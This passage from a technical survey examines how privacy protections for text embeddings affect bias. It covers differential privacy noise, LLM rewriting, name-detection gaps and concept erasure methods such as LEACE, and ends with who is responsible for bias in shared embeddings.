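The paper compares the words nearest to each noisy vector. After the Mahalanobis method, the three words nearest to the noisy vector for *police* were *police*, *authorities* and *officials*, which reveals the original word. After the new method, neighbourhood-aware noise, they were *posing*, *smiling* and *lying*. The new method also did best on four tests of how useful the vectors remained.

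However, the formula adds no noise to a word with no links, because the word forms a neighbourhood by itself and its Δᵢ is zero. The guarantee still formally holds, because it only requires linked words to be hard to tell apart. The method was meant to help the most isolated words, but it can leave them with no protection. This may affect many words, because the experiments used a strict rule for linking.

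Unequal noise could also change biases. If one religion's name lies in a sparse neighbourhood and another's lies in a crowded one, the first name gets more noise, which shrinks its cosines more and weakens its associations, both good and bad. The difference between the two religions' associations could then grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to what anyone wrote about them.

### A language model trained on rewritten text

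Arnold and colleagues tested how training on rewritten text affects a model's stereotypes. They trained one BERT model from scratch on ordinary web pages and others on the same pages rewritten word by word at ε = 10 and ε = 5, using GloVe to choose the replacements. The table gives each model's stereotype scores, where 50 is neutral. Pseudo-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words in ordinary text.

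| Test | Ordinary text | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word: gender | 62.0 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| StereoSet, missing word: race | 60.6 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| StereoSet, missing word: profession | 60.6 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| StereoSet, missing word: religion | 59.0 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| StereoSet, missing word: average | 60.5 | 57.1 | 53.8 |
| StereoSet, next sentence: average | 57.2 | 55.0 | 52.3 |
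| CrowS-Pairs: race | 52.3 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs: sexual orientation | 67.9 | 61.9 | 51.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs: physical appearance | 47.6 | 61.9 | 49.2 |
| Pseudo-perplexity | 94 | 503 | 2,056 |

Arnold and colleagues conclude that stronger privacy generally reduces stereotypes, but not for every social group. The reduction may instead have occurred because the model became weaker, since weak models tend to look neutral. At ε = 5, the pseudo-perplexity was 22 times as high as for the ordinary model (last row of the table). Excluding religion, the average for missing words at ε = 5 is exactly 50.0, the score expected from guessing. The team did not report StereoSet's language modelling scores, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

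The increases are harder to attribute to weak models, but they are also small. The religion score comes from only 78 items, and its rise from 59.0 to 65.4 means the model chose the stereotype on 51 of them instead of 46. Chance could easily account for those five items, and it could also account for the four-point rise for race on CrowS-Pairs, which has 516 pairs about race. By the team's measure, the effects on CrowS-Pairs were negligible except for sexual orientation and physical appearance, and the score for appearance rose and then fell back.

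Arnold and colleagues repeated the experiments with three random seeds and took the results as a sign that the patterns were real. Repetition reduces the uncertainty from random replacements, but not the uncertainty from having few test items, because every run used the same ones.

The experiment therefore gives little evidence that rewriting makes a competent model fairer, and only weak evidence that stereotypes in GloVe can enter the text through the replacements. A direct test would be to rewrite the same pages with two embeddings, one more stereotyped than the other, and compare the resulting models.

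### What remains after names are gone

Most organizations use the simpler method of deleting names, addresses and other identifiers. This can stop a reader from recognizing an individual, but it often leaves clues to the person's group, as it did in the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) gives an example in which a casual phrase, "uni days", revealed that the writer had a degree.

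In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such clues matter in hiring. They wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. A résumé's versions all had the same qualifications but listed different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Language models could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but needed the combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies to infer gender.

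The team then had 18 language models compare each version with a résumé that had no such details. The win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese and Caucasian versions tended to rank highest, and Malay and Indian ones lowest. When four of the models compared résumés that differed only in the languages listed, the Chinese version won most often in all four, although none of the jobs required a particular language. That preference is harder to justify than one based on a robotics club, which might be evidence of a candidate's skills. Because the clues were deliberately stereotypical, the results show that models can react to them but don't measure how large the effect is with real applicants.

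A language model can add clues to a person's gender when it writes a document, and these can remain after the name is removed. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous job profiles with 40 different names and had language models write résumés from them in German. They then deleted the names and neutralized gendered words, for example changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple classifier still guessed the gender of the deleted name correctly for 83% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 88% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. It did little better than chance at guessing whether the name was German or Turkish.

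Most of the leak came from a few words. All the models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann*, which the cleaning program changed to *Fach-mann/-frau* but didn't merge with *Fachkraft*. Mapping both words to one term would remove that clue, but someone would have to find it first. As a better precaution, the team suggests that applicants leave their names out of the prompt.

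### Whose names the software misses

Deleting names works only if the software recognizes them. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine programs that remove names from medical records. The test records were 100 templates based on real hospital discharge notes, filled with names from 16 sets that differed in gender, race, popularity and the decade when the names were popular. The best program found 97% of the names and the worst found 63%.

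Eight of the nine programs had statistically significant differences between racial groups. The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all found White and Hispanic names more reliably than Black and Asian ones. The popularity of a name doesn't explain the whole gap, because on average the programs were better at finding very rare White names than more common Asian names.

Names that are also English words, such as *An* and *Cleveland*, were the hardest to find. This doesn't fully explain the gaps between groups either, because they remained when the White, Black and Asian patients all had such names.

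Retraining the open-source program spaCy on medical notes filled with names from all 16 sets raised the share of names it found from 62% to 95%, when tested on names that weren't in those notes. Using only popular names raised the share to 74% but more than tripled the racial gap, which a hospital would miss if it checked only the overall figure.

Large language models have a similar weakness. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested them on about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One was *Albanir*, a rare Brazilian name that resembles *Albania*. Each name appeared in two-sentence texts that would make sense with either a person or a thing. GPT-5 found 97% of common American first names but only 72% of the unusual names, and 12% of those that resembled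 minerals. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and human volunteers recognized only about two-thirds of a sample of the harder names. The study did not compare ethnic groups, but people whose names are rare in English text are likely to be more exposed.

When software misses one group's names more often than another's, it protects that group's privacy less. If it deletes 98% of one group's names and 90% of another's, the second group's names are five times as likely to remain in a published record.

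### Rewriting by language models

A language model can reword whole sentences, changing a writer's style as well as individual words. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini to polish texts by people of known age, gender and politics. They trained classifiers to infer these traits from the original texts, then ran the classifiers on the polished ones. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores.

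| Trait | Original text | Polished text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |

Polishing removed most of the classifiers' advantage over guessing for age, but only about a third of it for gender. An attacker who trained a classifier on polished text might predict these traits more accurately. After polishing, the classifiers too often labeled authors as older, male or Democratic. Polishing therefore hides some women by making their writing look more like men's, rather than by making everyone's writing neutral.

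The models in that study were only improving the prose, whereas *I Am No One* (2026) describes a method designed for privacy. A program lists the habits that mark one author's style, and a language model rewrites the text without them. Because the method starts from the individual author, it may leave in features of a dialect that the author shares with a community.

Other methods add a formal privacy guarantee. A language model picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, and making that choice more random gives a smaller ε. Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, applied two such methods to 9,691 web documents, with ε between 10 and 250. With both methods, the rewritten documents had fewer personal pronouns, direct questions, and words for time and place than the originals. Personal and persuasive writing became more like an impersonal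 report.

Arnold did not measure stereotypes, but losing pronouns could affect them. It removes clues to people's gender, which helps their privacy, but it can also remove evidence against a stereotype. If "She repaired our boiler" becomes "A plumber repaired the boiler", most readers will probably imagine a man, and a model trained on the new sentence has one fewer example of a woman doing the job.

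Rewriting is least likely to remove stereotypes that a writer states openly. Sourati and colleagues found that polished texts stayed very close in meaning to the originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases. A program that preserves the meaning of "girls are bad at maths" will also preserve the stereotype, even if it hides who wrote the sentence.

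## Can bias or a sensitive attribute be erased from the vectors?

Engineers can change embeddings so that no linear method can detect a chosen attribute, such as gender. A neural network can often still detect it, and so can a linear method that compares only people in the same occupation. The methods in this section target a chosen attribute directly, whereas private training, noise and rewriting affect bias only as a side effect.

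Removing a bias and hiding an attribute can be the same operation. In the recruitment search described earlier, the difference d between the average vectors of women's and men's biographies produced the gap in scores and helped an attacker guess gender. Setting d to zero removes both the gap and this help to the attacker. An engineer has to know the gender of the people in a sample to calculate d, so hiding an attribute usually requires collecting it first.

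### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues remove bias in two steps, using the gender direction g that they calculated from ten pairs of words. The first step, neutralizing, applies to every word that ought to be neutral. It subtracts the word's component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

In an invented two-dimensional example, g is (0, 1), *nurse* is (0.8, 0.6), *she* is (0.6, 0.8) and *he* is (0.8, −0.6). The cosine between *nurse* and *she* is 0.96, and the cosine between *nurse* and *he* is 0.28. The component of *nurse* along g is 0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0.8, 0), and rescaling to unit length gives (1, 0).

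*Nurse* now has no gender component, but it is closer to *he* (cosine 0.8) than to *she* (0.6) because the two pronouns also differ in their first number. The second step, equalizing, corrects this by replacing both first numbers with their average, 0.7, and giving the pronouns equal and opposite gender components that restore their length to 1. *She* moves to (0.7, 0.71) and *he* to (0.7, −0.71), so *nurse* has a cosine of 0.7 with both.

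After the two steps, every neutral word is equally close to both words in each pair on the engineer's list. Equalizing can also erase distinctions that are useful in a language model. For example, *grandfather* can mean to exempt existing cases from a regulation, but *grandmother* can't. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that changes the vectors less. They report that their methods greatly reduced gender bias and that the vectors could still be used to group related words and solve analogies.

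### What the projection leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that this kind of projection hides the bias instead of removing it. Afterwards, *nurse* may be no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which people also associate with women.

Neighbouring words stay close after neutralizing because the projection removes only one of 300 dimensions, and most of the similarity between words comes from the other 299. For example, if two words each have a cosine of 0.3 with the gender direction and 0.5 with each other, their cosine after neutralizing is (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.45.

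Gonen and Goldberg tested the vectors published by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and a version of GloVe that another team had trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate so that it could be deleted. They first used a standard clustering program to divide 1,000 words into two groups by their vectors alone. These were the 500 words that had leaned furthest towards each gender before debiasing. They then trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to predict which way each had originally leaned, and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time on both tests. They also checked whether the number of male-leaning words among a job's nearest neighbours still correlated with the job's original lean.

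| Test | Projection: before | After | Modified GloVe: ordinary | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between jobs' lean and neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The WEAT associations were also still significant in the projected vectors when the team used first names to represent men and women. The p-values were about 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and the arts, and 0.047 for science and the arts.

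These results show that a program can recover a word's original lean, but not that the lean remains in the vectors as a separate signal. The 1,000 words included *bra*, *sew* and *diets* on one side and *teammates*, *training camp* and *knee surgery* on the other. A program could separate many of them by subject, as words about clothes or sport, even if the vectors held no trace of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues meant to preserve such links, and listed those among fashion words and among football words as worth keeping.

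The difference may not matter for an application, though. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to favour men from biased hiring decisions. It could do so without using *he* or *she*, by relying on words stereotypically associated with men. A debiased embedding would still place those words close together, so the program could extend its preference from the words in its training data to others like them.

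### Letting a classifier find the directions

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removes many directions, which it learns from the data. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. The classifier's weights form a direction, and the method subtracts every vector's component along it, so that classifier can no longer predict the attribute. The method then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

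After the team applied 35 rounds to GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learned directions worked much better than directions chosen by hand. Accuracy was 54.4% after the team removed ten learned directions, compared with 80.7% after they removed the directions of ten pairs such as *she* and *he*. The associations in the three WEAT tests with first names were no longer significant.

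But a small neural network still recovered the words' original lean with 85.0% accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that another will fail. The neighbours had not changed much either, as their correlation with a job's original lean fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Removing dozens of directions may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which followed *Null It Out*, found that a single projection along the difference between the groups' averages blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do. The single projection also changed the similarities between other words less, but the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores.

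### LEACE and the guarantee of equal averages

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. A linear predictor multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Vectors linearly guard an attribute if no linear predictor can guess it better than a constant guess can, under any convex measure of error. Convex measures include those that engineers normally use to train linear classifiers. The paper proves that linear guardedness holds if and only if all the groups defined by the attribute have the same average vector.

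If all the groups have the same average vector, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. With a convex measure of error, a linear predictor's average error on a group is at least as large as its error would be on the group's average vector. When the groups share that vector, the predictor gives the same answer for every group's average, so it does no better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, a predictor that shifts its guess slightly along the direction of the difference will beat the best constant guess.

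For two groups, equal averages mean d = 0, the condition that also removes the average gap for every job advertisement. Many changes to the vectors would achieve this, including replacing them all with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear change that moves the vectors the least, measured by their average squared distance from where they started:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

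Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from x. With two groups it simplifies to

r(x) = x − t(x)d, where t(x) = d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)

and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the numbers in the vectors. LEACE therefore moves every vector along d, by an amount that depends on all its numbers.

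Suppose a collection has four biographies, each represented by two numbers. The women's average is (2, 0) and the men's is (−2, 0), so d = (4, 0) and μ = (0, 0). The first number has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. This gives t(x) = (x₁ − x₂) / 4, so LEACE changes (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂).

| Biography | Original | Ordinary projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
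| First woman | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second woman | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| First man | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second man | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods give women and men the same average, (0, 0). The ordinary projection sets the first number to zero and moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 5, while LEACE moves them by 4. Within each sex, the biography with the higher second number also has the higher first number, and LEACE preserves that pattern. Once calculated, the LEACE formula works on new biographies without a record of the person's gender.

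*LEACE* applied its method to BERT vectors of the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Linear classifiers could then only guess at gender. An occupation classifier fitted to the original vectors was right 77.3% of the time on the erased ones, down from 79.3%, and the typical gap between the sexes in correct guesses fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. But refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 15.8 points, four-fifths of its original size. This happened even though the classifier was linear, the kind the method is meant to guard against.

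### What equal averages do not cover

Equal group averages limit linear predictors, but a nonlinear predictor can use other differences between the groups. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for half of the women, −1 for the other half, and 0 for all men. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor learns nothing about gender from this number, but a predictor that squares it can identify everyone's gender because the result is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man.

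Equal average scores don't ensure that women and men are shortlisted at equal rates either. Suppose women and men both score 0.54 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for women and 0.06 for men, and an employer interviews everyone above 0.62. If the scores are normally distributed, about 2% of the women and 9% of the men get an interview.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to extend the iterative method to nonlinear attackers. It trains a neural network to predict the attribute and uses its gradients to move each vector towards the boundary where the network's prediction changes from one group to another. *LEACE* notes that erasure methods built to resist one type of nonlinear classifier have not worked well against others. It conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the vectors, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data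 arose.

Erasure also does little against embedding inversion. For an attribute with two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction from a BERT vector of 768 numbers. An attacker could probably still reconstruct much of the text from what remains, possibly including a first name or pronoun, but none of these studies tested this.

### When gender and occupation go together

Another likely reason the gap returned after refitting is that gender can be hidden across a whole collection but still detectable among the nurses in it, as Ravfogel and colleagues had pointed out. In their test on the biographies, they therefore trained each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. The typical gap fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points under a procedure that includes retraining the occupation classifier on the erased vectors. But accuracy fell more than with LEACE, from 80.9% to 75.2%,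 and the method used 300 classifiers.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the two kinds of guardedness can conflict. They consider an organization that releases embeddings for one permitted task and wants to hide a sensitive attribute. Their experiments use only images, but the theorem holds for any embeddings, as long as the task and the attribute each have two possible values.

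Suppose the task is to tell nurses from other people in a collection of biographies, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Of the women, 70% are nurses, and of the men, 30%. The difference, which He and colleagues call β, is 0.40. Anyone who knows a person's occupation can already guess at gender without an embedding, and the best possible result is

AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2 = 0.70

AUROC is another name for the AUC used earlier for toxic comments. Here it is the probability that a guesser rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man, and 0.5 is chance. In 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of such pairs, the woman is a nurse and the man is not, so the guesser ranks them correctly. In another 42%, both or neither are nurses, and a coin toss gets half of those right, which adds 21% and brings the AUROC to 0.7.

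He and colleagues argue that this inference comes with the permitted task. An eraser should remove only the information about gender that the embedding gives beyond what a person's occupation reveals. Removing all linear information about gender forces a choice. For example, suppose a linear nurse score is initially 1 for every nurse and 0 for everyone else. The last two rows show the scores after an eraser subtracts 0.4 from every woman's score so that women and men have the same average.

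| | Nurses | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Men, before | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Women, after | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.30 |
| Men, after | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

Before erasure, gender can't be inferred from the score among people with the same occupation, but women's average score is 0.40 higher than men's. Erasure makes the two averages equal, but female nurses now score 0.6 and male nurses 1, so a nurse's gender can be inferred from the score. The gap between female nurses and men who aren't nurses also shrinks from 1 to 0.6.

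No other adjustment avoids the problem. If a linear score has the same average for women and men within each occupation, then

women's average − men's average = β × (nurses' average − others' average)

When β isn't zero, the left side can be zero only if nurses and others also have the same average, and then the score no longer helps to find nurses. Vectors that keep a linear signal for occupation can therefore hide gender across the whole collection or within each occupation, but not both. The same conflict arises with a stronger eraser that also removes nonlinear information. If the vectors as a whole reveal nothing about gender but still help to identify nurses, they must reveal something about gender within at least one occupation.

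### Tests on faces and chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. The values of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684.

On the images used to calculate the LEACE eraser, a linear classifier's AUROC for the sensitive attribute was exactly 0.5 in every case, as is mathematically guaranteed. On new images it was between 0.538 and 0.554, because the averages of a new sample never match perfectly. A neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. Among images with the same task label, the best attacker still reached 0.860 to 0.900, so LEACE had left more than 90% of the original advantage over chance.

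Most of that leakage was nonlinear, and much of it is unrelated to the conflict between the two guarantees. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations.

The hospital experiment is more realistic. It used 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could therefore predict whether a tube was present with an AUROC of 0.886.

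The team also tested a modified eraser called task-conditional LEACE. In the nursing example, it would calculate the difference between the average vectors of female and male nurses, and the same difference among people with other jobs. It uses the LEACE formula but makes P cover both of these directions, instead of the single difference between all women and all men. Women and men then have the same average vector within each of the two job groups, but their overall averages still differ because different numbers of women and men are nurses.

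The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from a model trained on radiographs. For the attacks, lower is better.

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Guess the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detect pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
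| Detect pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that the embeddings reveal information beyond the diagnosis. A hospital could easily misread the first row as showing otherwise, because the attacker's score after LEACE, 0.804, is below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

The modified eraser recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the linear detector had lost with LEACE, with about the same leakage among images with the same diagnosis. LEACE had also made treated cases of pneumothorax harder to detect than untreated ones. This is expected from the table of nurse scores, because most images with a tube show a pneumothorax, just as most women in the example are nurses. Neither eraser stopped a neural network from detecting tubes.

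Another method made the leakage worse. It subtracts the average difference between the groups from each vector, much like taking 0.4 off every woman's score. With this method, a neural network's AUROC for images with the same diagnosis was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than with the original embeddings, depending on the model.

The evidence for the modified eraser comes mainly from this one pair of attributes, and only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax. On the faces, its advantage over LEACE on the permitted task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Nearly all of that advantage came from the pairs with the strongest associations. Nobody has tested the modified eraser on text. A collection with 28 occupations might need up to 28 directions, and enough women and men in each occupation to estimate them.

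Choosing between the erasers is also a choice about fairness. A hospital that wants to treat equally experienced nurses alike has reason to compare women and men within the occupation. Someone who thinks stereotypes pushed men out of nursing may object that this comparison treats the gender imbalance as a fact about the task. An organization that shares one set of vectors for many purposes has no single task within which to compare people.

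### Noise combined with erasure

Four studies add noise to text embeddings to try to make them more private, and some also try to make applications fairer. The earlier discussion of noise covered two of them, *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* and *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*. The other two are *CAPE*, by Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, and SPARSE, a method by Tsai and colleagues.

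| Study | Protection | Leakage tested | Fairness tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Noise | Gender, age, named people | Gaps in accuracy |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Noise and an adversary | Gender, dialect | Gaps in correct guesses |
| Plant and colleagues | Noise and an adversary | Gender, location, age | No |
| Tsai and colleagues | Noise aimed at chosen information | Names and other sensitive words | No |

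An adversary is a second classifier that tries to guess the sensitive attribute from the vector during training. The program trains this classifier to guess well, and at the same time trains the encoder to make it fail while keeping the main task accurate:

encoder's objective = error on the main task − λ × adversary's error

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the attribute. But a new classifier, trained after the encoder is finished, can often recover what the adversary could not. Noise with a valid differential privacy guarantee limits every attacker, linear or not, so Maheshwari and colleagues combined adversarial training with this kind of noise.

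Lyu and colleagues used only noise. On blog posts, it reduced an attacker's average accuracy for gender and age from 66% to 50%, slightly below the 53% expected from always guessing the more common group. On news articles, they compared how accurately a classifier recognized the topic when an article did or didn't mention a certain person. For three people, the gaps in accuracy fell from 18.8, 15.4 and 10.8 percentage points to 16.9, 12.2 and 6.0. This test measures unequal accuracy between kinds of article, not between social groups. The doubts raised earlier about the privacy guarantee and the reported accuracy also apply to these results.

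Maheshwari and colleagues added an adversary to the corrected form of this noise. They measured how well a new neural network could predict gender or dialect from the finished vectors, and the gap between groups in correct predictions. They report that the combination gave more private vectors and fairer classifiers than noise, an adversary or iterative nullspace projection alone, with comparable accuracy. Of the four studies, theirs gives the best evidence that one method can improve both privacy and fairness.

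Plant and colleagues used a similar combination on British product reviews, with predicting star ratings as the main task. They first used the faulty noise calculation of Lyu and colleagues and later replaced it with the corrected one. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses with the corrected noise at ε = 0.1. The ratings column comes from the models trained to hide gender.

| Training | Star rating | Attacker: gender | Attacker: location | Attacker: age group |
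|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 65.9 | 85.3 | 23.4 |
| Adversary | 81.8 | 63.2 | 84.6 | 18.8 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 60.5 | 85.2 | 17.9 |
| Noise and adversary | 74.6 | 60.3 | 84.4 | 17.7 |

Plant and colleagues conclude that the combination protects privacy best. But the figures suggest that the noise had destroyed nearly everything in the vectors. If 74.4% of reviews have the same star rating, a program that gives every review that rating is right 74.4% of the time, and its F1 score, averaged over the ratings in proportion to how common they are, is

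0.744 × (2 × 0.744 / 1.744) = 0.635

That is the F1 score reported for noise alone, and the result for the combination fits the same pattern. The size of the noise makes this plausible. The method scales each vector so that the absolute values of its numbers add up to 1, then adds noise with a scale of 2 / 0.1 = 20 to every number. Neither an attacker nor a legitimate user can learn much from such a vector. A fairness test would also have been misleading, because a program that gives every review the same rating treats women and men identically.

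Tsai and colleagues avoid some of this damage by adding noise only where it matters. Their method takes sentences that contain sensitive words, such as names or diseases, and makes a copy of each without those words. It then learns a mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for each number in the vector, that picks out the few numbers a classifier needs to tell the originals from the copies. Numbers with a high weight get a lot of noise and the rest get almost none. The probability density of a noise vector z is proportional to

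e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖² = Σ zᵢ² / (mᵢ + 0.000001)

and mᵢ is the weight of the i-th number, rescaled so that the weights average 1.

The same formula determines how strongly each number is protected. The method satisfies metric differential privacy with the distance between two vectors measured by ‖z‖ instead of ordinary length. If two texts differ by 0.1 in a number whose weight is 0, the distance between them is 100, so the guarantee allows an output to be up to e^(100ε) times as likely for one text as for the other. Information that the mask misses is therefore almost unprotected.

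Tsai and colleagues report that their method leaked less information and kept the vectors more useful than two methods that spread the noise evenly, in tests with six datasets, three encoders and three inversion attacks. They did not test fairness. Even a mask trained to find gender would not remove an average gap between women and men, because this noise averages zero, as evenly spread noise does.

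## Who answers for bias when embeddings are released or shared?

Several parties share responsibility for bias in released embeddings, and none of them can find and correct all of it alone. The publisher can change the vectors but seldom knows how people will use them, while the user knows the purpose but may have neither the original text nor the encoder. Privacy protection makes testing for bias harder because it withholds the same information from an auditor as from an attacker. European and New York rules on hiring put most duties on the companies that build or use the finished software, and few on the embeddings' publisher.

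### From publisher to user

Consider a recruitment agency that downloads an encoder, embeds its applicants' CVs and sends the vectors to an employer, whose software ranks them.

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the encoder | Training text, encoder | The CVs and the purpose | The next version of the encoder |
| Agency | CVs, a copy of the encoder, some applicants' gender | The employer's decisions | The text, and the vectors before sharing |
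| Employer | Vectors, its own decisions | The CVs, perhaps the encoder | The ranking program |

Access to the text matters a great deal for reducing bias. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tried two ways of making their CV-scoring program fairer. One was to delete names, pronouns and titles from the biographies before embedding them, which requires the text. The other was adversarial training, which an employer with only the vectors could use if it also knew the applicants' gender. The table covers four of the nine embedding models they tested. It shows the gap, in percentage points, between the share of the best men and the share of the best women that the program found.

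| Embedding model | Neither | Adversarial training | Deletion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 56.8 | 33.1 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| RoBERTa | 54.5 | 21.2 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 48.8 | 39.1 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 52.7 | 35.1 | 8.9 | 25.2 |

Deletion alone beat adversarial training alone with eight of the nine models. Adding adversarial training to deletion sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, but these differences are uncertain. Judging by the percentages, the best candidates were 49 men and 51 women, so one person changes the gap by about two points. Even after deletion, a classifier guessed gender correctly for 75% to 80% of the synthetic applicants, compared with 97% or more before.

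A user who can't change the encoder can still change the order of its results. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for systems that pass several documents to a language model. They divided the documents by group, varied which group's document appeared at each position, and recorded how the model's answers changed. A weighted sum of the bias at each position predicted the bias of the answers in 17 of 24 settings. The user can then choose relevant documents whose predicted effects cancel out. This requires a group label for every document. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a system that refuses every question would have a bias of zero.

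The publisher couldn't have made this correction for everyone. Kim and colleagues found that canceling a language model's political bias required a slightly liberal embedder for one model (−0.22) and a strongly conservative one for another (0.53).

### How bias passes to later users

ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial, shows how little a user has to do to inherit a bias. It trains a simple classifier on published GloVe vectors to tell positive words from negative ones, using a standard list of both. The classifier correctly labels 95% of the words it hasn't seen. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores. "Let's go get Italian food" scores 2.04, and the same sentence with *Mexican* scores 0.39. "My name is Emily" scores 2.23, while "My name is Shaniqua" scores −0.47. The word list wasn't about names or nationalities, so the differences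 must come almost entirely from the vectors.

In *Bias in word embeddings*, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in German. They trained GloVe on the German Wikipedia and, separately, on social media posts about political parties, then built a sentiment classifier on the vectors. The classifier rated German first names as positive and foreign ones as negative.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues also compared a correction that a publisher could make with one that only the user could make. The publisher's correction removed the good–bad component from the vectors of words that should be neutral. The user's correction rotated the classifier's boundary to be perpendicular to the line from *bad* to *good*, so that other associations no longer affected the score. The user's correction worked much better, because the classifier had learned associations that the publisher's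 correction left in place. The researchers conclude that correcting only the embeddings is not enough.

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, 2019) reports that standard methods of debiasing word embeddings can increase the bias of a program that guesses people's occupations. The proposed explanation is that debiasing removes noise from the gender information that remains, which makes that information easier for the program to use.

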